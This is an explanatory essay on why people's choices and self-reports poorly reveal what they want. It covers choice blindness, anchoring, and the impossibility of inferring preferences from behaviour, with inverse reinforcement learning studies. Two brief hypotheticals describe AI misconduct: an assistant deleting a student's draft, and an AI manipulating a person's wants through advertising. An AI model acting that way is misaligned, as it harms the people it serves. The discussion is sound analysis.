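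One problem is that people can choose only among the options they have, and the best of these may not be what they want. Stafford borrows an example from the writer Tom Slee, in which a man falls down a remote well and his friend offers to throw him a rope for $1,000,000. The man will pay, but he would rather have had the rope for free. The same problem arises in more ordinary cases, such as buying a used car. Suppose buyers would pay $14,000 for a sound car and $10,000 for one with hidden defects, but can't tell them apart. A buyer who thinks the odds are even might offer $12,000. Owners of sound cars won't sell for less than $14,000, though, so anyone who accepts her offer must have a defective car. She therefore offers $10,000 and gets a defective car, which isn't what she wanted. Strictly, her purchase reveals only that she preferred this car at that price to no car.

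Edelman would deal with this by asking people how they came to have the options they chose from. His example is Janet, who takes a miserable job to feed her children and says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. If that value guided her search, she should be able to list various ways of taking responsibility that she considered. If she was just desperate for money, her list will be narrower, and Edelman would not count the job as an expression of her values. The proposal is sensible, but it requires a long interview, and it makes the evidence from people's choices depend on what they say about themselves.

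False beliefs cause a similar problem. In an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, a man eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. An observer who knows only what he ate will conclude that he likes eating wasabi by the spoonful and will wrongly predict what he does next.

Choices can also reflect lapses of self-control. A woman who buys cigarettes on Monday and pays for a course to stop smoking on Tuesday has revealed two conflicting preferences. An economist could say that her preferences changed overnight, or that the cigarettes were a lapse. The two purchases look alike on her bank statement, and most people who call the cigarettes the lapse do so because of what she says about smoking.

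### Defending choices they did not make

Self-reports might fill these gaps if people knew what they had chosen and why. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested this with a card trick. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times in each session, he secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

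Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including people who said later that they had noticed something raised the total to no more than 26%. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to spot than swaps between similar ones. Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of unswapped choices. Some people praised features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde. A few instead described the face they had originally chosen, saying they had picked a solemn woman because she smiled, so some trace of the original choice survived.

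The same group later had people taste jams and smell teas, then secretly switched the samples. People noticed at most a third of the switches overall, and at most half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that people also invent their explanations of choices they really made. These explanations resemble the ones people give for choices they didn't make, so a listener can't tell a true account from an invented one by how it sounds. The resemblance doesn't show that people invent both, because a true account can sound as confident as an invented one.

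Later experiments suggest that people keep more of their original judgement than they show. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated the faces of 20 women on a ten-point scale of sympathy. The experimenters then asked them to explain some of their ratings, including three that the experimenters had shifted by three points. People missed nearly 41% of the changes. When the experimenters then admitted altering some ratings and asked for the originals, people gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials.

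Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap and say nothing. They ran the task on a computer instead of using a conjuring trick, and measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the screen showed the rejected picture on 8 of 30 trials. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the experimenters explained what they had done and asked people to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet. People marked 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and rarely marked unswapped pairs. Of the ten participants who had never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

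The evidence is weaker for black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original task. In that version, 23 people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils widened even for swaps they never identified, but that could reflect surprise that didn't reach awareness. To report a swap, someone holding a photograph also has to accuse the experimenter of trickery, whereas someone at a computer can blame a slip of the finger. In three experiments by Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable, which supports the idea that such social pressure matters.

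This suggests that people know their own choices better than their self-reports show, which is a problem for anyone relying on those reports. Eight of the ten participants who had not mentioned the swap told Grassi and colleagues that they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen. Whether people don't notice a swap or are too polite to mention it, the listener hears a sincere-sounding defence of something the speaker didn't want.

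Honest and accurate reports can also be too short to show what someone wants. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 people's written descriptions of how an AI model should behave, which averaged 40 words. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some meant that they wanted the model to cite sources, others to follow expert opinion, and others to be willing to voice unpopular views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers as what was at the top of people's minds, and people might well have answered differently after another week's news.

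### What an irrelevant number does to a price

Choice blindness experiments change what people believe they chose, whereas Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's experiments in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) changed how much people were willing to pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Their answers had consequences, because each student had a chance of having to buy one of the products on the terms they had given.

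The fifth of students with the lowest numbers offered $16 for the keyboard on average, and the fifth with the highest offered $56. For the other products, the top fifth offered about two to three times as much as the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. They seemed to know which products they preferred, but not how much any of them was worth.

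Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant noise to rule out the possibility that the students just didn't know what keyboards cost. The noise has no market price, and people can try it before pricing it. They played a 30-second, high-pitched scream to 132 people and asked whether, hypothetically, they would hear it again for 10 cents or, in another group, for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for each of nine further bursts. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40, and experience with the noise didn't remove the gap.

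Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than a single price. Someone might be willing to pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If offered the ordinary bottle for $25, she might say yes or no. But once she has said yes, she has to value the rare bottle at more than $25. Her later choices will be orderly because she remembers the first one, and an economist who sees only the later choices will take them as evidence of a stable preference. Choices can look orderly even without that memory. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would still, on the whole, buy less of something when its price rose.

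Later results are mixed. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated part of the work in *One swallow doesn't make a summer* and interpreted their results as a failure to replicate it. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) describe a wider pattern in which an arbitrary number reliably shifts people's estimates of facts but has inconsistent effects on what they will pay. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results covering both kinds of judgment, found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, but a smaller effect or none in some conditions, including when people could see that the number was random.

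In one of the larger experiments, a random price had almost no effect on what people asked for. In Amsterdam, 316 people each received a bottle of wine and rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price of up to €9.90. They said whether they would sell the bottle for that price, and then gave the lowest price they would take. The fifth who had rolled the highest prices asked for only 7% more than the fifth who had rolled the lowest. The obvious randomness of the dice may not explain the small effect, because the American students presumably also knew that their social security numbers had nothing to do with keyboards. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* suggests that real money may explain some of the difference between studies, but it can't explain all of it, because the original students could have ended up paying. The safest conclusion is that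 people often have only a rough range in mind for what something is worth to them, and that an irrelevant number can sometimes move them within it, though usually by less than the keyboard prices suggest.

### Desires sampled through the day

People's wants look more stable in ordinary life. In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Wilhelm Hofmann, Roy Baumeister and colleagues gave 205 adults a device that signalled them at intervals for a week. Each time, participants reported any desire they were feeling or had just felt, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with their other goals, whether they had tried to resist it, and whether they had acted on it. They reported 7,827 desires in total.

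Most of the desires caused little conflict with people's goals. When one did, people tended to resist it, with mixed success. A companion paper found that they most often failed to resist desires to use media and to work. So for most of the day, what people do is a fair guide to what they want, and the hard cases are concentrated in a few areas, including phone use.

In the study, participants' personalities mattered more for how strongly they felt a desire and whether it conflicted with their goals. The situation, such as whether they had been drinking or were with people who were already doing the thing, mattered more for whether they resisted the desire and whether they gave in. This suggests that reports of desire and conflict reflect the person, and that the final choice depends more on the setting. Part of this pattern may come from the method, though, because participants reported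 both their personalities and their desires themselves, and someone who tends to describe themselves as torn will do so in both reports. The goals were also ones participants said they had, so a reported conflict doesn't show how much the person cared about the goal.

### People who correct their own choices

A person who makes inconsistent choices may regard one of them as a mistake. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first asked participants which general rules they wanted their decisions to follow, with a financial incentive to answer carefully. Under one such rule, transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had said they wanted to follow, the experimenters pointed out the conflict and let them change the choices, give up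 the rule, or leave both as they were.

Most participants wanted most of the rules. Many of those who had broken one then changed their lottery choices to fit it, which was more common than giving up the rule. They probably weren't just agreeing with whatever the experimenters showed them, because few people picked the opposite rules that were also on the list. In an older study, however, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments for and against one of the standard rules, and those who had broken it mostly stuck to their choices. The order may matter, because people who have just said they want to follow a rule have more reason to bring their choices into line with it than people who see the rule only after breaking it.

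The revised choices don't necessarily show what people wanted all along. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. She can make her choices consistent by changing any one of them, but each change puts a different option on top, and transitivity gives her no reason to prefer one change over another. Her revision shows that she wants to be consistent, and perhaps that she sees one choice as a slip, but she might have just made up the ranking she ends up with. Similarly, the wine drinker who remembers saying yes to $25 is consistent because he fits his later answers to that one. Researchers could test for this by showing people the same conflict in a different order, or some weeks later. If people settle on the same ranking, it probably existed before anyone asked.

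### The dispute over the inner rational agent

Economists disagree about how to treat inconsistent choices when judging whether a policy makes people better off. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) proposes still relying on choices but drawing fewer conclusions from them. Under its main rule, one option is better for someone than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. Suppose a woman would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one. The rule implies that she is better off with the keyboard than with $10, and better off with $70 than with the keyboard. It doesn't settle whether she should buy the keyboard for $30, because her choice at that price depends on which number she saw.

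To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices when independent evidence shows that the person misunderstood what they were choosing. In their best-known example, American visitors to Britain look left and step in front of a car coming from the right. This doesn't show that they wanted to be hit, because they thought the road was clear. The wasabi would be another case. The keyboard is harder, because neither number gave the woman a false belief about it, so the analyst has no grounds for discarding one price and keeping the other.

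Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected to a more ambitious version of this idea in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argued that many behavioural economists treat a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that causes errors of attention, memory and self-control. On this view, the economist's job is to correct these errors and find the consistent preferences underneath. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden think that no psychological theory supports this picture. They consider a person in a cafeteria who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. With unlimited attention, memory and willpower, this person would see every dish and know its calories, but might still find the cake more appealing when it is at the front. Good reasoning doesn't require the cake's appeal to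 be independent of its position, so removing the person's errors need not leave a single preference between cake and fruit.

The argument is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel than against its main targets, because they don't claim that anyone has hidden consistent preferences. They would leave cake and fruit unranked. But their rule ranks fewer options the more someone's choices depend on presentation, and it gives the least guidance about the people and situations where a helper most needs advice. Sugden instead proposes judging policies by whether they give people more opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want, consistent or not. This respects people's choices, but in the cafeteria it leaves the decision between cake and fruit largely to whoever arranges the display.

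### Which wants depend on the asking

Both sides can agree that some wants survive a change of presentation, and the experiments suggest which ones. Rankings of similar things hold up much better than amounts, as the business students showed. Familiarity and personal importance also seem to help. Grassi and colleagues describe one study in which children choosing between well-known chocolate brands caught about 85% of the swaps, and another in which people noticed almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. People also catch more changes to views they hold strongly and to choices they were confident about.

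People's answers are least stable on questions they had little reason to settle before someone asked, such as which of two strangers is prettier or how many cents they would want for listening to an annoying noise. People can also give unstable explanations for a stable want. Someone may consistently prefer one jam to another but make up the reason on the spot, so asking people what they want is generally more reliable than asking why.

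Experiments of this kind are hard to run on the wants that matter most. People choose a career or decide to have a child only a few times, and researchers cannot offer them the same decision again, described differently. The decision also changes the person who makes it. If people partly form their wants by pursuing them, someone content with a career ten years later may not have wanted it at the start.

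## Why behaviour alone cannot show what a person wants

Researchers could not work out what a person wants from behaviour alone, even if they knew what that person would do in every possible situation, including ones that will never arise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Researchers could run every one of Scott Alexander's button tests, close every road to the office and describe the same options in every wording. They would still have to assume something about what people want or how good people are at getting it, and that assumption can't come from the behaviour.

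### Planners and reward functions

A person's behaviour depends on two things an observer cannot see. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants, and the *planner*, p, turns the reward function into behaviour, including every bias and lapse. In symbols, p(R) = π, where π is the policy, or what the person does in each situation. An observer who knows π has to work backwards to p and R, but different pairs can produce the same π, much as 3 and 4, 2 and 6, and −3 and −4 all multiply to 12.

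The 12 rules out some numbers, such as 5, but behaviour rules out no reward function, because for any reward function and any policy, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Whatever a person does, her behaviour is therefore consistent with wanting world peace or wanting a spoonful of wasabi, depending on which planner we assume she has. This theorem holds even for an observer who has seen what she does in every circumstance, whereas the thermostat argument depended on there being no correct range of circumstances in which to judge a want.

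Economists and computer scientists already knew of milder ambiguities. Adding 5 to every option's score, for example, doesn't change which option is best. Some of these ambiguities disappear when an observer watches the same person in different surroundings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and AI researchers infer preferences, describes a proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. But that proof assumes the observer knows the planner. If the planner is unknown too, watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the policy already specifies what the person would do in all of them.

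This is a difficulty for the account of wants as persistent aims. The woman who takes the train when a flood closes the road seems to want to get to the office. But it is logically possible that her planner would produce exactly these movements whatever she wanted. To infer a want from her flexibility, an observer has to assume that people who reach the same outcome by many routes are usually trying to reach it. Hardly anyone would dispute this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*, because they concern what counts as a want or a mistake and cannot be learned from any amount of observation.

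### Eight nights out of ten

Suppose that on eight nights out of ten, a woman watches another episode of a series instead of going to sleep. The following four readings all fit her behaviour perfectly.

| Reading | What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | The episode on eight nights, sleep on two | Takes whatever scores higher that night | Leaving her alone |
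| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows the same pattern whatever the scores | Nothing |
| Anti-rational | Sleep on eight nights, the episode on two | Takes whatever scores lower that night | Making her do the opposite |
| Tempted | Sleep on most nights | Often gives in to a pleasure that is close at hand | Making it easier to stop |

The rational reading needs some difference between the nights, such as an early train or a dull series, but the observer can always suppose one. Most people would hesitate between this reading and the tempted one without considering the other two. But the ten nights give no reason to dismiss those two, and neither would a complete record of her life.

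The mistake could be serious. *Regret*, in the technical sense, is the difference between what someone gets and the best they could have got. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever an AI does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. Behaviour excludes no reward function, so the AI can't exclude that one. If an assistant turns off the television, the woman may have badly wanted to watch the episode, and if it leaves the television on, she may have badly wanted to sleep. Tossing a coin would halve the worst expected loss, and no strategy can guarantee anything better. The theorem covers only the worst case, so an AI that guesses sensibly could do far better in practice, though it couldn't justify the guess from behaviour.

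### Why simpler explanations do not help

When several explanations fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not rule out the anti-rational reading, even though that reading looks contrived. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its *Kolmogorov complexity*). Their argument has four steps.

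1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. So a planner and reward function that fit can't be much simpler, taken together, than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a few extra lines of code produce the rational, indifferent or anti-rational reading. For the rational one, score whatever the person does as 1 and everything else as 0, and add a planner that picks the highest score.
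3. These readings, which the paper calls *degenerate*, are therefore about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be.
4. Take any other reading, including the sensible one. Reverse the sign of every score and have the planner pursue low scores instead of high ones. The two changes cancel, like the minus signs in −3 × −4, so the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer.

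Someone who prefers simple explanations therefore can't tell a sensible account of a person's wants from its exact opposite.

The regret bound and the result that any reward function fits are both proved. The results about simplicity are also proved, but only for programming languages in which operations such as "pick the highest" and "reverse the sign" are short. Ordinary languages meet this condition, but someone could invent one in which a single character stands for the sensible reading. Researchers have suggested other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, since the indifferent reading runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate reading. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude the three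 standard degenerate readings, but the paper sketches replacements that use one of these readings in some situations and another in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible reading is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They argue for this conjecture but do not prove it. A sensible reading has to specify the exact size of every bias and explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers shifted the prices people offered for chocolate more than for wine. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and even the order of the questions can change what people say about their own values. So a sensible reading contains some information about the interpreter that isn't in the behaviour.

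These are good reasons to expect the conjecture to be true, although the paper's last one, that nobody has found a simple recipe despite centuries of trying, is weaker than the others. The argument depends little on the conjecture, because even if the conjecture is false, the sensible reading is only as simple as the degenerate ones and its own opposite.

### Noisy choices

In practice, researchers choose a planner in advance. The most common choice is a person who is rational apart from random noise, so that better options are more likely but not certain. If the amount of noise is set to 1, the model is

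ln(probability of watching ÷ probability of sleeping) = value of watching − value of sleeping.

The woman watches with probability 0.8 and sleeps with probability 0.2, so the left-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39. An observer using this model will conclude that she wants to watch and values watching 1.39 more than sleeping.

Economists and AI researchers arrived at this formula separately and disagree about what the noise is. According to Rawat and Rust, economists assume that people choose the best option every time, partly for reasons the observer can't see. In an early AI version, the noise represents error. The two nights of sleep are therefore well-judged exceptions on the first view and slips on the second. Neither view allows the *eight* nights to be the slips, because under the formula, people choose what they want more often than what they don't. That assumption is reasonable for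 most behaviour, but here it decides in advance which nights show what the person wants.

The model's good fit is not evidence that it is right. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can fit any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. For the woman, this gives −0.22 for watching and −1.61 for sleeping, which again differ by 1.39. To infer more than this, researchers fix one of the values themselves. In a study of how people read serialised fiction, included in the survey, Lee and colleagues set the value of quitting at zero so that they could separate the appeal of the current episode from the hope of better ones to come. But a reader who quits at midnight gets some sleep, and one who quits at lunchtime goes back to work, so zero can't be right for both. If the fixed value is wrong, the inferred wants are wrong too, even though the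 model fits just as well.

### Temptation and delay

Evidence from psychology suggests that people discount later rewards in a way that the simple noisy model leaves out. In *hyperbolic discounting*, the value of a reward at a given moment is

value = reward ÷ (1 + delay).

Suppose the episode is worth 4 to the woman, feeling rested in the morning is worth 10, and the morning comes three periods after the episode. At night, the episode is worth 4 ÷ 1 = 4 and the rested morning 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, so she watches. Four periods earlier, the episode is worth 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 and the rested morning 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25, so she plans to sleep. Her preference changes one period before the episode, when both are worth 2.

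Adding the usual noise to the night-time gap of 1.5 gives an 82% chance of watching, so she watches on roughly eight nights in ten. The same behaviour therefore fits both a woman who values the episode more than a rested morning and one who values the rested morning two and a half times as much as the episode. Her plans might help to distinguish these cases. If she sets the television in the afternoon to switch off at eleven, temptation becomes a better explanation than a plain preference for the series.

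Exponential discounting, which most models assume, reduces value by the same proportion in every period and never produces such a reversal. If value falls by 30% each period, the episode is worth more than the morning both at night (4 against 3.43) and in the afternoon (0.96 against 0.82). No other kind of discounting is consistent over time, as Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

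They give the example of someone considering a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising −16 and the benefits 30, with each step one period after the last. Beforehand, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. After buying the membership, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A *resolute* person sticks to the plan and exercises. A *naive* one buys the membership and doesn't use it. A *sophisticated* one foresees that they wouldn't use it and doesn't buy it, so an observer could easily conclude that this person has no interest in exercise.

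All three have the same reward function, and Skalse and Abate note that the "best" policy no longer has a single meaning for them. They also proved that in almost any environment, even unlimited data about a hyperbolic discounter would not pin down the reward function well enough to work out what that person would do if they discounted consistently. This ambiguity remains even if the observer already knows how the person discounts, so it adds to the problem of the unknown planner.

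The formula also doesn't determine which of the woman's preferences is her want. Concluding that she really wants to sleep because 10 is more than 4 treats the discount as an error. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), a paper on how people choose what to learn about themselves, suggests that the answer depends on why a preference changed. The earlier preference seems the right one to go by if someone gave in to temptation, and the later one if they fell ill or became a parent. A father who planned to sleep through the night but gets up for a crying baby has reversed his plan much as the woman did, yet nobody would call it weakness of will, because people think caring for a baby is a better reason to lose sleep than watching television.

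### Learning wants and biases together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers both the biases and the wants of simulated people walking to lunch. Alice sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but the route passes a donut shop and she goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café. A model that allows only for random errors can't explain Alice's route well, because if she had wanted a donut, she could have gone to another branch of the same shop that was closer to where she started.

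The program starts with a range of possible wants, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels. It calculates how likely the observed walk would be under each combination, and gives more weight to the combinations that make it more likely. For Alice, it finds that either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive discounter who slightly prefers the café. Beth could be a sophisticated discounter avoiding temptation, or she could have been heading for a noodle shop on the way without knowing that it was closed. When people wrote their own explanations of the two walks, the program could represent most of the common ones, including mistaken beliefs as well as temptation.

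In the last test, someone ate at the donut shop on two days out of three and took Beth's detour to the café on the other. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, while a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the person preferred the café (with a margin of error of 7 points), which is close to an even split and only weakly supports the program's answer. Still, the test shows how one detour can be stronger evidence of what someone wants than two lunches, as the timer on the television might be stronger evidence than several late nights.

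Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases to include, and they counted the undiscounted scores as the person's preferences. They also judged the program by whether it agreed with human observers. That test is reasonable for a choice of lunch, but it counts the program as successful when its normative assumptions match people's, whether or not those assumptions are correct.

Listing biases in advance is risky, because people may have one that isn't on the list. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An AI that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the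 draft so the student could do it again.

Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn the planner. They knew about the impossibility result and stated their assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who always pursues the opposite of what she wants also plans in the same way every time. So they also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

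They tested this on simulated agents moving around small grids in search of rewards. Some agents were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation. They scored each method by how much reward an AI would earn by acting on the wants it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaged over all the agents, an AI that assumed perfect rationality earned 67%, and one that assumed noisy rationality earned 80%. The network earned about 90% when it had first seen tasks with known rewards, and about 86% when it started from the assumption that the agents were close to rational. With neither the known rewards nor that assumption, it earned almost nothing, between −4% and 3% depending on the training method. This is roughly the effect one would expect the impossibility result to have on a real learning program.

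The network also introduced errors. When the agent was perfectly rational, using an exact planner led to 98% of the maximum reward, while using the learned one led to about 87%. Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed and suggested combining learning with what psychologists already know about bias. Their agents were all simulated, so they had a correct answer to compare with, which nobody has for a real person.

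A person's bias can help an observer infer what she wants, if the observer knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from both, whichever she prefers, so an observer learns nothing about her preference, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she likes better.

### Small errors in the model of a person

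*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that researchers know the standard models are wrong for most real people, but few had studied how much this matters. The error is also not apparent from the result. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that a wrong model still yields a well-defined reward function, but it need not be the person's own.

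An observer who is even slightly wrong about how steeply a person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can badly misjudge what that person wants. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how differently two reward functions rank the available policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. It proves that either mistake, however small, can put the inferred reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one, a distance at which the two are almost unrelated.

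A small error about how much a person discounts future rewards can lead an observer to badly misjudge what she wants. Suppose that a reward of 1 tomorrow is worth 0.90 to a woman today, but the observer believes it is worth 0.91. Now suppose the observer adds to her reward function an imaginary place where she gains 910 on entering and loses 1,000 on leaving a day later. The observer calculates that a visit is worth nothing to her (910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0), so the addition doesn't change her predicted behaviour. At her actual discount rate, the visit would be worth 10. If the figures were a million times larger, this imaginary place would matter more than everything she cares about, yet the observer's model would still fit her behaviour exactly.

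A sensible observer would never propose such a reward function. Skalse and Abate proved that large errors are possible but not that they are typical, and they accept that restricting the candidate reward functions may soften some of their results. But any restriction is another assumption about what people want, and that assumption has to be correct.

Small errors about the behaviour itself can also matter. Someone who watches the series on 51 nights in 100 behaves almost the same as someone who watches on 49, but the noisy-choice model ranks their options in opposite orders. Mistaking one for the other does no harm if both are nearly indifferent, but it could do a lot of harm if they care greatly and their choices are just very noisy. Misjudging the amount of noise changes the estimated strength of a preference but not the ranking. If there is twice as much noise as the observer thinks,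 the woman's preference for watching is 2.77 instead of 1.39.

Most of this work assumes that people already know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out, such as a person who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. The paper first assumes only that the person's choices improve, so that their average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best by copying the person's last choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person likes the other options, because people soon stop choosing them. Under a stronger assumption, that the person chooses noisily according to estimates that approach the truth, the observer can recover how much the person likes every option, apart from a constant.

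An observer has to assume more in order to learn more. Both versions also assume that experience brings people closer to what they want. So if a woman goes from watching three episodes a week to watching on eight nights in ten, the observer will conclude that she has discovered how much she likes the series.

### How people manage it

People infer each other's wants all the time, and often agree, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the impossibility result applies to people too, so they must be using assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A friend who heard about the late nights would probably guess that the woman would like more sleep. The friend assumes that tired adults want to sleep and that a cliffhanger at midnight is hard to resist. Anyone who relies on the friend's guess adds a normative assumption that people's shared judgements about wants and mistakes are right.

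Those judgements could be a good starting point for an AI system, which could learn them from the enormous amount people have written about one another. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the system would be learning from people's opinions about wants and treating them as authoritative. But a system can understand these opinions well enough to predict what people will say without using them to decide what to do. People can also share a mistake, as in the studies of the "true self", where observers tended to find in a stranger whatever they themselves approved of.

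What the woman says, such as telling us at breakfast that she wishes she had gone to bed, is evidence of what she wants, but it is also behaviour. The indifferent planner could produce the same words along with the rest of her behaviour, and an anti-rational woman would say the opposite of what was true. To use her words as evidence, an observer has to assume that sincere statements usually match wants. That is much more plausible than assuming that every late night was a success, but the choice-blindness experiments show that it is sometimes false. And if she says at midnight, just as sincerely, that she wants to see how the episode ends, the observer also has to decide which statement counts for more.

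The theorem is only about behaviour, so it does not apply to brain data. Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to illustrate what such data could add. Alice holds a hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is playing with great confidence. She stays in. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he will. Her decision is the same either way, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

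This evidence could count heavily against the indifferent reading. If a brain contained something that represented the rested morning and guided the person towards it, it would be hard to maintain that she wanted nothing. But the observer would need to know what each part of the code or brain represents. Variable names in a program can be misleading, and neurons have no such labels. The observer would also have to assume that wanting something means having a particular kind of internal state, and neither neuroscientists nor philosophers agree on which kind.

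The most promising objection is that the missing assumptions may be weak ones that almost everyone accepts. Armstrong and Mindermann hope so too, and say their result is no reason for despair. Two projects have relied on assumptions that nobody is likely to dispute. In one, described by Rawat and Rust, researchers assumed that people generally choose their routes sensibly. They inferred what travellers care about from 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. In the other, researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and could then infer what the players believed about where to serve.

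Keeping several readings of a person's wants open is not automatically safer than choosing one. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an AI that can change a person's behaviour through manipulative advertising or something worse. The AI assigns a small probability to the possibility that whatever the person does afterwards is what she really wants. If it can give her wants that are very easy to satisfy, even that small probability may make manipulation look worthwhile.

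Weak assumptions also help least in cases like the television. If people are mostly good at getting what they want, the woman wants to watch the episode. If plans made in advance count for more than choices made on the spot, and she plans to go to bed, she wants to sleep. If tired adults want rest, she wants to sleep whatever she plans. Each assumption is plausible, and a route planner would rarely have to choose between them, but an assistant deciding whether to turn off the television would. It could ask the woman which assumption to use, but her answer might depend on whether it asked at noon or at midnight, so it would still have to decide when to ask.

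## What happens when AI systems learn from clicks, ratings and approval

A company with hundreds of millions of users can't keep asking each of them what they want. Instead, it records what they click, watch and rate, and trains its software to get more of the responses it counts as good. This assumes that people want whatever they respond to. The assumption is often right, since someone who watches a whole video about mending a bicycle probably wanted to see it. But people also respond on impulse, and the company mistakes those impulses for wants when it decides what to show them next.

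### Chips and salad

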